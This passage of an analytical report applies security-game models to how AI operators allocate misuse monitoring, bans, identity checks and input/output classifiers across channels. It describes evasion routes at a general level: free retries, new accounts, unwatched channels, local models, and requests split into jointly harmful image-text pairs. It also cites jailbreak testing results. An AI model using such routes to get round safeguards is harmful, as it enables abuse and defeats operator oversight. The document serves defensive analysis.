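Blattman and colleagues doubt that the typical study could detect much displacement. The median study has fewer than 30 hot spots in each group, and some look only one or two blocks away. Such studies would miss a small increase in crime on each of thousands of streets. The researchers therefore ran a much larger trial in Bogotá, with 1,919 streets. For eight months, police nearly doubled their patrol time on 756 of these streets, and the city improved services such as lighting and clean-up on 201. The researchers also tracked crime on about 78,000 nearby streets.

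They estimate that the program prevented about 100 reported crimes on the treated streets, while crime in the city as a whole rose by about 800, or 2 percent. Neither figure is statistically significant. Displacement alone could not explain the citywide increase, since about nine crimes would have had to appear nearby for each one prevented. Much of the increase may therefore be noise. But the trial appears to rule out a citywide reduction of more than 2 to 3 percent.

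Property crimes rose by an estimated 990 and violent crimes fell by 177. Neither change is significant by itself, but the difference between them is. Blattman and colleagues suggest that a thief who wants money will still want it when police guard one street, and so may steal on another, whereas someone about to start a fight may calm down if the police are there at the right moment.

### Cocaine routes

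Cocaine traffickers have a very strong motive to keep smuggling. The US government spends billions of dollars a year intercepting shipments between South America and the United States, yet the area traffickers use grew from 2 million to 7 million square miles between 1996 and 2017. In *Modeling cocaine traffickers and counterdrug interdiction forces as a complex adaptive system*, Magliocca, McSweeney and colleagues (2019) built a simulation of Central America to test whether interception itself could have caused the spread.

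Each month, two simulated trafficking organizations choose routes based on expected profit and past losses. If an organization loses more than it can tolerate, it opens new sites. Otherwise, it drops its riskiest ones. A simulated interdiction force goes where it expects to seize the most.

The simulation reproduced the southward shift of the trade, and its simulated volumes roughly matched US government records in most of the areas tested. When Magliocca and colleagues gave the interdiction force more capacity, it seized more cocaine, but the number of active sites did not fall. The total value of the seizures also did not rise significantly beyond the baseline capacity.

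Another version had no central organizations, and each local site made its own decisions. Traffic then never reached some of the remote areas that real traffickers used, because local handlers knew only their own neighborhood and could not see that a longer, safer route existed.

Magliocca and colleagues conclude that interdiction is why trafficking is as widespread as it is, but a simulation can't establish that. Their model assumes that losses lead traffickers to open new sites, so the spread of the simulated trade is unsurprising. The good match with the records supports their explanation but doesn't exclude others. Supporters of interdiction argue that it keeps cocaine prices higher than they would be in a legal market, so it may achieve something even when traffickers move.

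### What decides whether people move

People seem most likely to move when they have a lasting motive, know of a good alternative, have the skills to use it and can get there easily. Centrally organized traffickers meet all four conditions. The Jersey City offenders wanted to continue but disliked unfamiliar places. The drivers in Rajasthan could easily have taken another road but wrongly believed it was guarded.

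The security game can include the cost of moving. Let s be what it costs an attacker, in effort or lost skill, to leave a familiar channel a for another channel b. The attacker moves only if

v_b(1 − c_b) − s > v_a(1 − c_a),

with v for value and c for coverage, as before. Displacement is full if this holds for every attacker, and partial if it holds only for some.

In the running example, suppose all attackers normally type their requests and switching to any other channel reduces their payoff by 2. The best coverage is then 43 percent for images, 53 for text, 4 for audio and none for video. If attackers who are indifferent between text and another channel stay with text, the operator's expected loss is 3.74, compared with 5.11 under the standard plan. The operator can guard text more heavily because attackers are reluctant to leave it.

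If attackers actually have no difficulty moving, they will switch to images and the loss will be 5.74. The new plan is therefore better than the standard one only if at least 32 percent of attackers find switching as hard as the plan assumes. An operator who does not know that share would risk fairly little by choosing a plan between the two.

### What carries over to AI misuse

None of these studies involved an AI system, so any conclusion about AI misuse is an inference. Switching channels is probably easy, since someone who can type a request can usually photograph it or read it aloud within a minute. Attachment to familiar places, which kept offenders in Jersey City from moving, should therefore matter less. But attackers who have spent a long time becoming skilled at one method may not want to start again in another channel. The paid testers who found ways past Anthropic's classifiers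 needed 27 hours on average.

Attackers' motives vary as much as those of street criminals. The Florida man who typed threats into ChatGPT was presumably closer in motive to the violent offenders in Bogotá than to the thieves. A fraud group that earns money from its requests is more like the cocaine traffickers, especially if its members share what works.

The attacker's goal also limits the alternatives. Someone who wants a fake sexual image of a classmate needs a tool that edits or generates images. Stricter checks on text answers would not affect them, and stricter checks on image editing would send them to another image tool rather than to another channel. For this kind of abuse, moves between services may therefore be more common than moves between channels.

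Other patterns can look like displacement. A banned group that also used a rival company's model had an alternative, but it may have used both from the start. A burst of abuse through a weakly guarded image editor may come from new users the editor attracted rather than from people who left another channel because of stricter checks. To document switching, an operator would need account records or a trial on a random group of accounts, like the one described earlier.

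Even then, the operator can follow an account only while it sends requests. A user who stops after a refusal may have given up, opened a second account or gone to another company. The researchers in Rajasthan could count accidents on every road in the area, but no AI company can see everywhere its former users might go.

### An alternative outside the service

If an AI service refuses a request, the attacker can try a rival service or download an openly available model and run it on their own computer, where no operator checks the inputs. The attacker therefore always has at least one target that the defender cannot guard.

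Let w be what the attacker expects to gain from the best outside alternative, after subtracting the trouble of using it. The attacker leaves the service when every channel there offers less than w. As in the earlier example of an attacker who could get help elsewhere, let w be 5.5. The table shows the harm under two assumptions about the alternative:

- It is a weaker model that is easy to use. Its help is worth 5.5 to the attacker and does 5.5 of harm.
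- It is as good as the guarded service. Its help is worth 10 and does 10 of harm, but setting it up costs the attacker 4.5 in effort.

| Monitoring | Attacker's best gain on this service | Loss on this service | Total harm, weaker alternative | Total harm, equally good alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| Half of one team's time | 6.67 | 6.67 | 6.67 | 6.67 |
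| 80% of one team's time | 5.62 | 5.62 | 5.62 | 5.62 |
| One team | 5.11 | 0 | 5.50 | 10.00 |
| Two teams | 3.12 | 0 | 5.50 | 10.00 |

With one team, the attacker leaves and the service's own loss falls to zero. If the alternative is weaker, total harm falls only to 5.5, and the second team doesn't reduce it further. If the alternative is equally good, total harm is no lower than with no monitoring, because the attacker's extra effort doesn't reduce the harm to the victim. The operator would have done better to stop at 80 percent of a team's time, because the attacker would then have stayed on the service, where the operator had some chance of stopping the attack.

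Real attackers don't all have the same alternative. Suppose that only 30 percent could set up the equally good model, and the rest would use this service or nothing. With one team, the loss on the service is 3.57 and total harm is 6.57. The operator would record a 64 percent reduction from the unmonitored level, although total harm had fallen by only 34 percent. Using only 80 percent of the team's time would lower total harm to 5.62. Adding a second team would lower it to 5.18, because once the attackers with good alternatives have left, more monitoring reduces the harm from the rest.

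An operator should therefore not weaken its checks in the hope of keeping attackers where it can see them, unless it knows much more about their alternatives than operators are likely to. But losing sight of them is a real disadvantage. If the man in Florida had typed his threats into a model on his own computer, OpenAI's reviewers could not have read them or reported him to the FBI.

w can change without any action by the operator. It rises as openly available models improve or become easier to run. If rival services tighten their checks, it falls, at least for attackers who cannot run a model themselves. A service's misuse figures could therefore improve only because a better model became available elsewhere. Developers cannot add checks to copies of a model that people have already downloaded, so joint action by AI companies cannot reduce w below the value of the models already in circulation.

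New functions within the service also add targets. If the operator in the running example launched an image-editing function worth 9 to attackers and left it unmonitored, the attackers' expected gain would rise from 5.11 to 9. Reallocating the same team's time, with 34 percent going to the new function, would lower the gain to 5.97. The operator could not predict this risk from past incidents, because a new function has none.

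The assumption of a closed list of targets therefore does not hold for AI systems. This affects how an operator should judge its success more than how it should divide coverage. For attackers who stay, equalizing the gains across channels is still the best plan, as long as the operator includes new functions from the day they launch. But if attackers are leaving, the operator cannot treat a fall in misuse of its own service as an equal fall in harm. This matters more as monitoring improves. With one team, the attacker leaves only for an alternative worth more than 5.11, but with two teams, an alternative worth 3.2 is enough.

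## Repeated attempts, account bans and the value of random checks

Airport police can arrest an attacker who fails, so a security game for airports can reasonably include only one attack and a large penalty for failure. When an AI system refuses a user's request, the user can often send another within seconds and may lose nothing.

### Free retries

Suppose the operator checks each image request independently, with the 48.9 percent coverage from the running example, and responds to a caught request only by blocking it. With coverage c, the attacker needs 1/(1 − c) tries on average to get a request through, or about two here. The chance of succeeding within five tries is 97 percent. Even at 99 percent coverage, the attacker would need only 100 tries on average, which would take 50 minutes at half a minute each.

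The attacker therefore gains the full 10 through images, as if nobody were watching. A penalty changes this. An attacker who keeps trying until one attempt succeeds fails c/(1 − c) times on average, so if each failure costs p, the expected gain on a channel is

v − p × c/(1 − c).

The table compares an attacker who has one attempt with one who can keep trying. In the third column, the operator keeps the plan that is best against a single attempt, and in the last two, the operator can plan for retries.

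| Penalty per failure | Gain, one attempt | Gain with retries, same plan | Gain with retries, best plan | Best plan for retries (image / text / audio / video) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.11 | 10.00 | 8.00 | 100 / 0 / 0 / 0 |
| 2 | 4.49 | 8.30 | 6.76 | 62 / 38 / 0 / 0 |
| 10 | 2.53 | 4.03 | 3.30 | 40 / 32 / 21 / 7 |

With no penalty, partial coverage is useless, and the team can do no better than watch images all the time and let the attacker gain 8 through text. With a penalty of 2, random coverage is useful again, but only on the two most valuable channels. The single-attack assumption is therefore badly wrong when failure carries no penalty, but it is a tolerable approximation when the penalty is about as large as the gain from a success.

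### Drawing accounts instead of messages

This calculation holds only if the operator makes a new random draw for every message. The operator could instead draw once per account and check every image from 48.9 percent of accounts. An attacker with one account then has a 51.1 percent chance of success however many images they send, and the expected gain returns to 5.11. Drawing once per shift, as with the tickets in the drum, has the same effect if the attacker can't wait for the next shift.

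Attackers who can switch channels weaken this protection. Under the ticket plan the team watches one channel at a time, so an attacker who is blocked on images can infer that nobody is watching text. An attacker who tries images first and then text would gain 9.02 on average.

The operator can do better by checking the selected accounts on every channel. If the channels carry equal traffic, one team can cover a quarter of accounts this way, which limits the attacker to 7.5. No other division of the team's time does better against someone who has one account, can switch freely and faces no penalty. Reading a whole account also gives reviewers more evidence. OpenAI notes that a message can seem harmless on its own while a pattern across conversations suggests something worse.

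Selecting accounts at random has two drawbacks. Each new account is a new draw, so an attacker who can open accounts freely needs only 1.33 on average to get one that isn't monitored. That account then stays unmonitored until the next draw, which helps an attacker who needs to send thousands of messages. An operator should therefore redraw from time to time, on dates that users can't predict.

Randomizing makes sense only for checks that take too much time or computation to apply to everything, such as having a person read an account's history. If there is enough computing power to run a classifier on every message, skipping some at random only gives attackers more chances.

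### Evidence that adds up

Retrying also exposes the attacker. If each attempt has a chance d of coming to the operator's attention, the chance that at least one of n attempts does so is

1 − (1 − d)^n.

If each attempt has a 5 percent chance of detection (d), the chance of detecting at least one is 64 percent after 20 attempts and 95 percent after 60. This calculation assumes the attempts are independent. Attackers usually fail many times before they find a method that works, so the search may be easier to detect than the eventual success. Once an attacker has a method that the classifier never recognizes, d is zero and further use adds no evidence.

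Harmless users accumulate flags too. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, 63 percent of harmless users who send 1,000 messages a month would get at least one flag that month. Suppose the operator banned users only after five flags in a month. An attacker who made 20 attempts in that time, each with a 50 percent chance of a flag, would almost certainly be banned, but so would about 3,700 in every million of these heavy users. The real number of mistaken bans would probably be higher, because some people, such as toxicologists and crime novelists, trigger false alarms repeatedly.

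Companies partly deal with this by escalating penalties. EconoTimes' *ChatGPT May Warn Over CSAM Requests; Repeated Violations Could End Accounts* (2026) describes warnings for people who seek child sexual abuse material, possible temporary suspensions, and permanent removal for repeated violations. OpenAI's *Transparency and content moderation* lists the severity of a violation and any past violations among the factors in the company's decisions.

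### What a success costs the attacker

A ban matters to an attacker only if it is expensive to come back. Let a be the cost of an attempt, b the chance that it leads to a ban, k the cost of a new account (not the common gain, as in earlier formulas) and s the chance of success. Each attempt costs a + bk on average, and a success takes 1/s attempts on average, so the expected cost per success is

(a + bk)/s.

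With invented values of $0.10 per attempt, a 5 percent chance of a ban on each attempt, $20 for a new account and a 20 percent chance of success, the attacker's expected cost per success is $5.50. The table shows how this cost changes when one or two of the values change.

| Change | Cost per success |
|---|---|
| None | $5.50 |
| New accounts are free | $0.50 |
| New accounts cost $40 | $10.50 |
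| Chance of a ban rises to 10% | $10.50 |
| Chance of success falls to 10% | $11.00 |
| Chance of a ban rises to 10% and chance of success falls to 10% | $21.00 |

Halving the chance of success always doubles the attacker's cost. Doubling the price of an account has a smaller effect because it raises only the part of the cost that comes from bans. If the operator bans nobody, the price of an account hardly matters. Better detection can also raise the attacker's cost in two ways at once, by stopping more attempts and by identifying more accounts to ban.

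That favors spending on detection when equal proportional improvements cost the same, but they often don't. Identity checks might raise the cost of a new account from $20 to $200, which would raise the attacker's cost per success to $50.50. To reach the same cost per success by blocking alone, the operator would have to cut the attacker's chance of success from 20 percent to about 2.2 percent. A service with free accounts and a reasonably good classifier may therefore get more from identity checks, while one that rarely detects misuse should improve detection first.

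The cost of an attempt includes the attacker's time. The paid testers of Anthropic's latest classifiers spent about 31 seconds per attempt, or about 17 cents' worth of time at $20 an hour. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates that, for some combinations of model and harm, attackers would spend at least $14,200 on queries to find a reusable method.

Attackers also have limited budgets. Tong and colleagues allow several attacks per period but cap their total cost, which is more realistic than a single attack or endless retries. With the other values as before, an attacker with $100 and a 1 percent chance of success per attempt can afford about 91 attempts and has a 60 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Doubling the cost of an account or halving the chance of success per attempt would lower that overall chance to just under 40 percent.

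*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) measures these costs in time instead of money. It describes how a developer could argue that its safeguards keep the risk from misuse below a set level. Paid testers try to get answers to a set of harmful requests. When the system would have banned a tester, it tells them so and adds time to their score instead. A second group of testers estimates how much time to add by trying to get back in after a ban, and experts adjust the estimate for illegal methods that testers cannot use.

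The developer then converts the delay into risk. If an attacker makes Q requests a day without safeguards, and evading the safeguards takes E(r) days for r requests, then

P_with(r/Q + E(r)) = P_without(r/Q),

where P is the chance of causing the harm after a given number of days. For example, someone who could make five requests a day might lose a fifth of a day on each one to refusals and bans. In 30 days they would get through 75 requests instead of 150, and their chance of success would be what it would have been after 15 days without safeguards. Combining this with estimates of how long people are willing to keep trying gives the reduction in risk. Clymer and colleagues call it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters.

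### Bans and identity checks in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic reported banning 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025), 690,000 in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025), and 1.45 million in the second half of 2025, or almost 8,000 a day (Anthropic, 2026).

These totals are a poor measure of misuse. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists opening an account from an unsupported location among the grounds for a ban. The totals also count accounts, not people, so one person who came back five times could add six bans. A rise in the totals could result from better detection, more misuse or cheaper accounts.

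The number of mistaken bans is equally uncertain. In the second half of 2025, users filed 52,000 appeals and Anthropic overturned 1,700 bans, about 3 percent of those appealed. If the bans that nobody appealed were mistaken as often, there would be about 47,000 mistaken bans in total. Unless Anthropic wrongly rejects many appeals, that estimate is probably too high, since people with a good case are more likely to appeal.

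A mistaken ban can seriously harm a legitimate user. According to 机器之心's *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, OpenAI banned a security researcher for "Cyber Abuse" and restored the account 11 days later with an apology. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Users Report Closures of Free API, Shared Team and Pro Accounts* (2026) says many users reported sudden closures in November 2026, and some said they had lost access to saved chats. These reports are unverified, and OpenAI had not explained the closures when the Chinese report appeared. A closure is a much heavier penalty for someone with months of work in an account than for an attacker who opened one that morning and loses almost nothing.

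Companies are trying to make it harder for banned users to return. OpenAI may ban a user's other accounts and try to detect new ones. 机器之心 reports that in early November 2026 OpenAI also began limiting how many paid accounts can share a device or payment card. This limit raises k in the formula for paid accounts, but it may also inconvenience families and small offices that share a card.

Under an Anthropic policy in effect since July 8, a small group of flagged users may have to provide a passport or driver's license and a selfie, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026). The company presents this as a way to appeal instead of losing the account. *Anthropic's new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* (Constantin, 2026) describes concerns about the collection of face data.

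This is gentler than a ban, but it probably does little to make new accounts harder to open. An attacker who receives the request can abandon the account and open another, unflagged one. Checking everyone at sign-up would close that gap but burden honest users much more. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* estimates that a check typically takes under five minutes, so a million users could spend up to 83,000 hours on it. The company does not accept digital or temporary paper IDs, which could exclude people who have no other document available.

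A compromise is tiered access, which requires more identification for more dangerous abilities. Anthropic already asks for identification when users try to reach "certain capabilities". The case for tiers grows as models become more capable. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI rated a model as critical for cybersecurity for the first time, meaning the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance.

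Bans and identity checks are also less effective when one account serves many people. An operator can't attribute flags to individuals behind a reseller's account, and a ban would cut off all the reseller's customers. Since November 20, services that pass on direct access to OpenAI's models have needed the company's approval, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026). This gives OpenAI a chance to ask how a reseller identifies its users.

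The penalty assumption is therefore most realistic where accounts are expensive, the operator links them to a person, and detection leads to a ban. For free accounts with no identity check, an operator should assume that the penalty is close to zero.

### One success or many

Some harms require a steady supply of successful requests, while others may require only one. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a group of accounts that promoted a supposed expert community based in Israel. An investigation that began with AI-generated social media posts led to a much larger operation, including a website with copied academic work. The campaign needed many pieces of content, and each was another chance to notice it.

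The difference changes the best division of coverage. Suppose that each successful message is worth v, the operator checks each message independently, and a catch ends the account. An attacker who needs volume then gets (1 − c)/c messages through on average before a ban, so each account is worth

v(1 − c)/c.

Equalizing this across the four channels gives very different coverage from the standard plan. The table also includes the earlier compromise that guarantees every channel at least 10 percent.

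| Coverage of image / text / audio / video | Gain if one success is enough | Gain per account if volume matters |
|---|---|---|
| 49 / 36 / 15 / 0 (standard plan) | 5.11 | Unlimited |
| 46 / 33 / 11 / 10 (10% minimum) | 5.36 | 50.4 |
| 33 / 28 / 23 / 16 (best for volume) | 6.72 | 20.5 |

Under the standard plan, an attacker who needs volume can use the unwatched video channel indefinitely. The 10 percent minimum prevents this with little downside, so it is worthwhile for an operator who faces both kinds of attacker. The campaign becomes unprofitable if a new account costs more than it is worth to the attacker.

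Waiting for five flags before a ban would multiply the figures in the last column by five but leave the best coverage for volume unchanged. It would work much worse against an attacker who needs only one success, because it allows five attempts. With 48.9 percent coverage on images, five attempts give the attacker the 97 percent chance of success calculated earlier.

For harms of that kind, the operator should focus its monitoring on blocking the first attempt, with thorough checks on every request in the most dangerous categories, because bans and accumulated evidence come too late to help much. Clymer and colleagues also acknowledge that their argument is hard to make where a few requests can cause significant harm. It assumes that an attacker needs at least two weeks and that the developer can fix a broken safeguard within a month.

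A ban also does nothing to stop someone who can cause harm without the AI system. In June 2025, OpenAI banned a user who later carried out an attack in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. The Next Web (2026) reports that about a dozen employees had reviewed the user's conversations about gun violence, and that some wanted to tell the police, but the company's leaders decided against it. O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, wrote to the Canadian government that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning" at the time. OpenAI's system for detecting repeat violators also missed the user's second account, which the company found only after the attacker's name became public.

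OpenAI has since loosened its criteria for contacting the police, which no longer require a user to mention a target, a method and a time. O'Leary wrote that the company would now refer the account it banned in 2025. Referral is a far heavier penalty than a ban, and a user cannot undo it by opening a new account. It can also seriously harm an innocent person. Rijo describes a Brazilian farmer whom police arrested after OpenAI passed on conversations in which he had allegedly planned to kill his son. He spent 54 days in custody and was released with an electronic bracelet. He denies guilt, and his lawyer argues that investigators received only his side of the conversations.

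## Attacks that use several channels at once, and checks placed where channels meet

An attack on an AI system can use several channels at once, as when a user sends a picture and a sentence together. A single check can also protect every channel, as when an operator checks the system's answer. The basic security game excludes both cases because it assumes that an attack falls on one target and that a guard protects only the target where it is placed.

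A photograph of a neighbor's front door is harmless, and so is a question about how long families usually go away in August. Together they may point to a planned burglary. A classifier that reads only one of them would be right to pass it, so improving either classifier would not help. The attacker therefore chooses among combinations of channels. Four channels allow 15 combinations, including each channel alone, and the running example has covered only four of them.

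### How well detectors read combinations

Wang and colleagues tested 15 detectors on several datasets, two of which pair images with text. Average recall was 0.63 on the set where the image was unsafe and the text harmless, and 0.39 on the set where each part was safe and only the combination was harmful. On average, the detectors missed most of the harmful pairs in the second set, even though they received both the image and the text.

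With every channel screened, the attacker in the running example could gain at most 2.32, through video. If a jointly harmful pair is worth 10, as much as an image attack, and recall is 0.39, the attacker can expect to gain 6.10 from it. The pair would still be the attacker's best option if it were worth only 4.

Other combinations are not much harder to detect than single channels. Average recall was 0.83 for text with an image, 0.87 for text with audio and 0.89 for all three, compared with 0.86 to 0.90 for each of those channels alone. Adding text and audio to video raised recall from 0.42 to 0.93. Audio alone reached 0.90, which suggests that it accounted for most of the gain. Much of this material comes from *Omni-SafetyBench* (Pan, Fu et al., 2026), whose audio-visual items repeat a harmful request across channels, so a detector has to recognize it in only one.

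Treating the channels as separate targets is therefore a reasonable shortcut when some part of an attack looks harmful by itself. When no part does, the shortcut fails, and an operator who relies on single-channel figures can badly overestimate the protection.

AI models are also less likely to refuse harmful requests that combine channels. Pan and colleagues turned 972 harmful requests into 24 versions each and gave them to 11 models, counting only the inputs that a model understood. On average, the models gave harmful answers to 16 percent of requests in a single channel, 31 percent of those that paired text with one other channel, and 37 percent of those that combined text, sound and pictures or video. The increase varied widely between models, from 7 to 11 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 18 to 60 percent for MiniCPM-o 2.6. The newest of these models are about a year old, so current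 ones may do better. But a good check on combined inputs seems to be most useful where the model itself is least reliable.

Links between channels can also help the operator. When Pan and colleagues gave MiniCPM-o 2.6 safety training on images with text, its rate of harmful answers fell from 62 to 14 percent on one type of image-and-text request. The rate also fell from 50 to 17 percent on requests that paired speech with text, although the training contained no audio. The basic game does not account for protection that spreads between channels in this way.

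Detectors that catch more of the harmful combinations tend to flag more harmless ones too. Wang and colleagues paired harmless images, recordings and videos with harmless instructions worded like those in known attacks. The average false-alarm rate was 46 percent for images, 29 percent for audio and 39 percent for video. The table lists four detectors' false-alarm rates for images and their recall on the jointly harmful pairs.

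| Detector | Recall on jointly harmful pairs | False alarms on harmless image pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner-Omni 7B | 73% | 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71% | 37% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 58% | 25% |
| OmniGuard 7B | 8% | 3% |

GuardReasoner-Omni had the highest recall, but it flagged harmless pairs as often as harmful ones. Further training does not necessarily help. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-Omni-30B as a safety detector, its recall on jointly harmful pairs rose from 37 to 49 percent, but its false-alarm rate on the harmless image pairs also rose, from 25 to 47 percent.

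Ordinary users rarely phrase requests like this, so these rates are much higher than an operator would see across all traffic. But even if only 2 percent of the 100,000 daily image inputs in the earlier threshold example had such wording, a detector with the average rate would raise 920 false alarms on them, most of the 1,100 that the service could tolerate.

### Games in which values do not add up

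A security game is additive if attacking two targets together is worth the sum of what each attack is worth alone. Wang and Shroff (2017), in *Security Game with Non-additive Utilities and Multiple Attacker Resources*, show what can go wrong when a defender wrongly assumes a game is additive.

Their example is a network of 20 computers. Its value is the sum of the squares of the sizes of its connected parts, so the intact network is worth 20², or 400. Knocking out computer 1 leaves 19 connected machines, worth 361, so the attacker gains 39. Knocking out computer 2 instead also gains 39. Knocking out both splits the network into two halves of nine, worth 81 each, so the attacker gains 238, far more than the 78 from adding the separate gains. Knocking out computer 3 or 4 alone gains 75, and knocking out both gains 142, slightly less than the sum of 150.

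A defender who can guard one pair of computers at a time, and who adds the values, guards computers 1 and 2 only 34 percent of the time. With the correct values, the defender guards them 63 percent of the time. The mistake would raise the attacker's expected gain from 89 to about 157.

Harmless parts that form a harmful whole are an extreme case of the same thing, since each part is worth nothing alone. They are also worse for the defender than the bridge, because guarding either computer 1 or computer 2 keeps the network in one piece, while checking only the photograph or only the question achieves nothing.

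When an attack can use several channels, the schedule matters as well as the coverage. Suppose reviewers watch images half the time and text half the time. They could alternate between the two, or they could watch both together in half the shifts and neither in the rest. If an attack uses both channels and each part looks harmful on its own, alternating always catches it, while watching both together catches it half the time. If the parts look harmful only in combination, alternating never catches the attack, and watching both together still catches it half the time.

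The operator therefore needs to know how often reviewers check each combination, not just each channel. The earlier 52 targets (four channels times thirteen categories of harm) form 1,326 pairs and 22,100 sets of three. Wang and Shroff prove that solving such a game is essentially as hard as finding the best single placement of guards when every relevant combination has its own score. Fast methods exist for some structures, such as tree-shaped networks, but not in general.

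Security games are harder to solve when the attacker can make several attacks at once, even if the values of the attacks add up. In *Security Games with Multiple Attacker Resources*, Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr give a fast method for solving the game when both sides move at the same time, but prove that it is NP-hard when the attacker sees the coverage first. *Non-additive Security Games* (2016) cites a study of power grids in which finding the defender's best reply is easy if the attacker can strike only one point on the grid, and NP-hard otherwise. Clanin and Bhattacharya note that researchers have studied non-additive games much less than additive ones.

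With only four channels, data are a larger obstacle than computation, because the operator needs a value and a recall figure for each of the 15 combinations. Wang and colleagues give recall by channel for nine of them. Recall for a single combination can vary widely depending on where the harm lies, as it does for the jointly harmful pairs.

### One check that every channel must pass

The operator can avoid part of this problem by checking the answer. Whatever combination of inputs an attacker uses, the system has to produce something useful to them. If the input check has recall d and the output check has recall o, an attack worth v to the attacker has an expected value of

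v(1 − d)(1 − o),

provided the two checks miss attacks independently. An output check with a recall of 0.6 would reduce the attacker's best gain in the fully screened example from 2.32 to 0.93.

Assuming that the two checks miss attacks independently is optimistic, as it is for any pair of classifiers. In the worst case, their misses overlap as much as possible. The table compares the two cases at an overall output recall of 0.6.

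| Attack | Gain, input check only | Gain with output check, independent misses | Gain with output check, overlapping misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 1.10 | 0.44 | 1.10 |
| Text | 1.12 | 0.45 | 1.12 |
| Audio | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| Video | 2.32 | 0.93 | 1.60 |
| Jointly harmful image and text, worth 10 | 6.10 | 2.44 | 4.00 |

When the two checks' misses overlap, the output check stops 60 percent of all attacks but only 31 percent of the video attacks that the input check missed. It stops none of the missed image, text and audio attacks, so an attacker using those channels gains as much as without the output check. An operator should therefore measure the output check's recall on attacks that have already passed the input check, because a figure from a general test set could be far too high.

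The true overlap is probably between these extremes. An output check reads different material from an input check, and a request hidden in a video may still lead to a plainly harmful written answer. This is a reason to expect an input check and an output check to be more independent than two input classifiers, but it needs testing for each channel.

### Reading the request and the answer together

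Like a check on a single input channel, an output check can also fail because it sees only part of the exchange. Some answers look harmless to a reader who has not seen the request. Anthropic's earlier system used one classifier for the request and another for the answer alone. Cunningham and colleagues found attacks that exploited this division, and replaced the pair with a single exchange classifier. It reads the request first, then reads each new batch of the answer together with the request as the model writes. It can stop the answer at any point.

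In paid testing, testers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in the older system in 695,000 attempts and 2 in the exchange classifier in 226,000, less than half the rate per attempt. The exchange classifier also refused only 0.038 percent of real traffic, compared with 0.073 percent for the older system. It used about 50 percent more computing power, but the later cascade brought computing use below the older system's level.

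The evidence on vulnerabilities is weaker than the totals suggest. At the older system's rate, testers would be expected to find about four vulnerabilities in 226,000 attempts, and they would find two or fewer by chance about one time in five. The two systems also differed in more than context. The older one used a smaller model to read answers, so some of the improvement may come from using a more capable model. They also guarded different Claude models, though Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this mattered much.

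The same principle should apply to channels, so a classifier that read the photograph, the question and the answer together should have the best chance of detecting the burglary. But Anthropic's results are for text, and Wang and colleagues' detectors show that a classifier can receive all the parts and still miss how they fit together.

### The weakest channel or the shared check

An operator with money for one improvement has to choose between strengthening the weakest channel and strengthening the check that all channels share. Counterterrorism researchers call this the choice between target hardening and overarching protection, such as border security. Powell included it in his analysis, and *Trade-offs between target hardening and overarching protection* (Haphuriwat and Bier, 2011) applied a model of it to critical sites in Wisconsin. By the model's own measure, the division it rated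 best was in some cases substantially better than the historical budget.

*A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2009) gives a simple rule for one version of the problem. It models a system as a network of steps leading an attacker to a prize. Spending on a step raises the attacker's cost of taking it, but some steps require more spending than others for the same increase. If there is only one prize, the defender should spend the whole budget on a set of steps that every route to the prize must cross, choosing the set that requires the least total spending to raise the attacker's cost by a given amount.

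Suppose the widths are 1 for text, 2 for images, 1 for audio and 3 for video, and the output check has a width of 4. Spreading a budget of 28 across the channels would make every attack require 28/7, or 4, units of effort. Spending it on the output check would make every attack require 28/4, or 7. The shared output check is the better use of the budget even though it is harder to strengthen than any single channel, because the alternative is to strengthen all four.

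The answer is less one-sided in the running example because one channel starts out unusually weak. With an output recall of 0.6 and independent misses, the attacker can gain 0.93 through video and at most 0.45 elsewhere. Halving the misses of either the video check or the output check lowers the attacker's best gain to 0.46, so the operator should choose whichever takes fewer resources. After the video check has improved, though, the attacker can gain nearly the same amount through video, text or images. Halving the best gain again would then take better checks on all three channels, or one further improvement to the output check.

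Strengthening the weakest channel makes most sense when that channel is clearly weaker than the others and carries little traffic. An output check reads every answer, so it can produce many more false alarms than a check on one such channel. On the service with 1.1 million inputs a day, a false-alarm rate of 0.05 percent would produce 550 false alarms a day from an output check, but only 50 from a check on images.

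The shared check works better when several channels are about equally weak, or when the operator does not know which is weakest. In the example, an operator who had not thought of the jointly harmful pair would improve the video check, and the attacker would still gain 2.44 through the pair. Halving the output check's misses would lower that gain to 1.22, even if no one had identified the weakness.

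Barth and colleagues also show when a single line of defense is a mistake. In their second example, the attacker gets a small reward for breaking into a web server and a larger one for reaching the database behind it. The defender does best by spending half the budget on each. If the defender protects only the database, the attacker can break into the web server unopposed. A similar problem arises with an AI agent that sends emails or changes files while it works. Harm can occur before the agent gives its final answer, so the operator would need to check those actions as well.

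### What a shared check can miss

Sometimes both the request and the answer are harmless in themselves. A bank might send a polite letter asking customers to confirm their details, but an impostor could use the same letter for fraud. An exchange classifier cannot tell the two apart if the user never mentions the purpose. Judgments that depend on context are difficult for detectors in general. Four of the best detectors in Wang and colleagues' tests averaged about 90 percent accuracy on plainly illegal or fraudulent requests, but 73 percent on unlicensed professional advice and 55 percent on other sensitive topics, such as ethics and politics. In these cases, a reviewer who can see the account's history may be more useful than a second classifier.

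A system that answers in pictures or speech as well as text has several output channels, so an operator could also have to divide limited monitoring among them. *A Decomposable Resource Allocation Model with Generalized Overarching Protections* (2023) covers the equivalent case in disaster planning, where an emergency service may protect only one region. The national problem remains tractable because a computer can solve it exactly by breaking it into smaller city-level problems. An operator could likewise include a text-only output check in the plan, as long as the plan does not count that check as protecting spoken answers.

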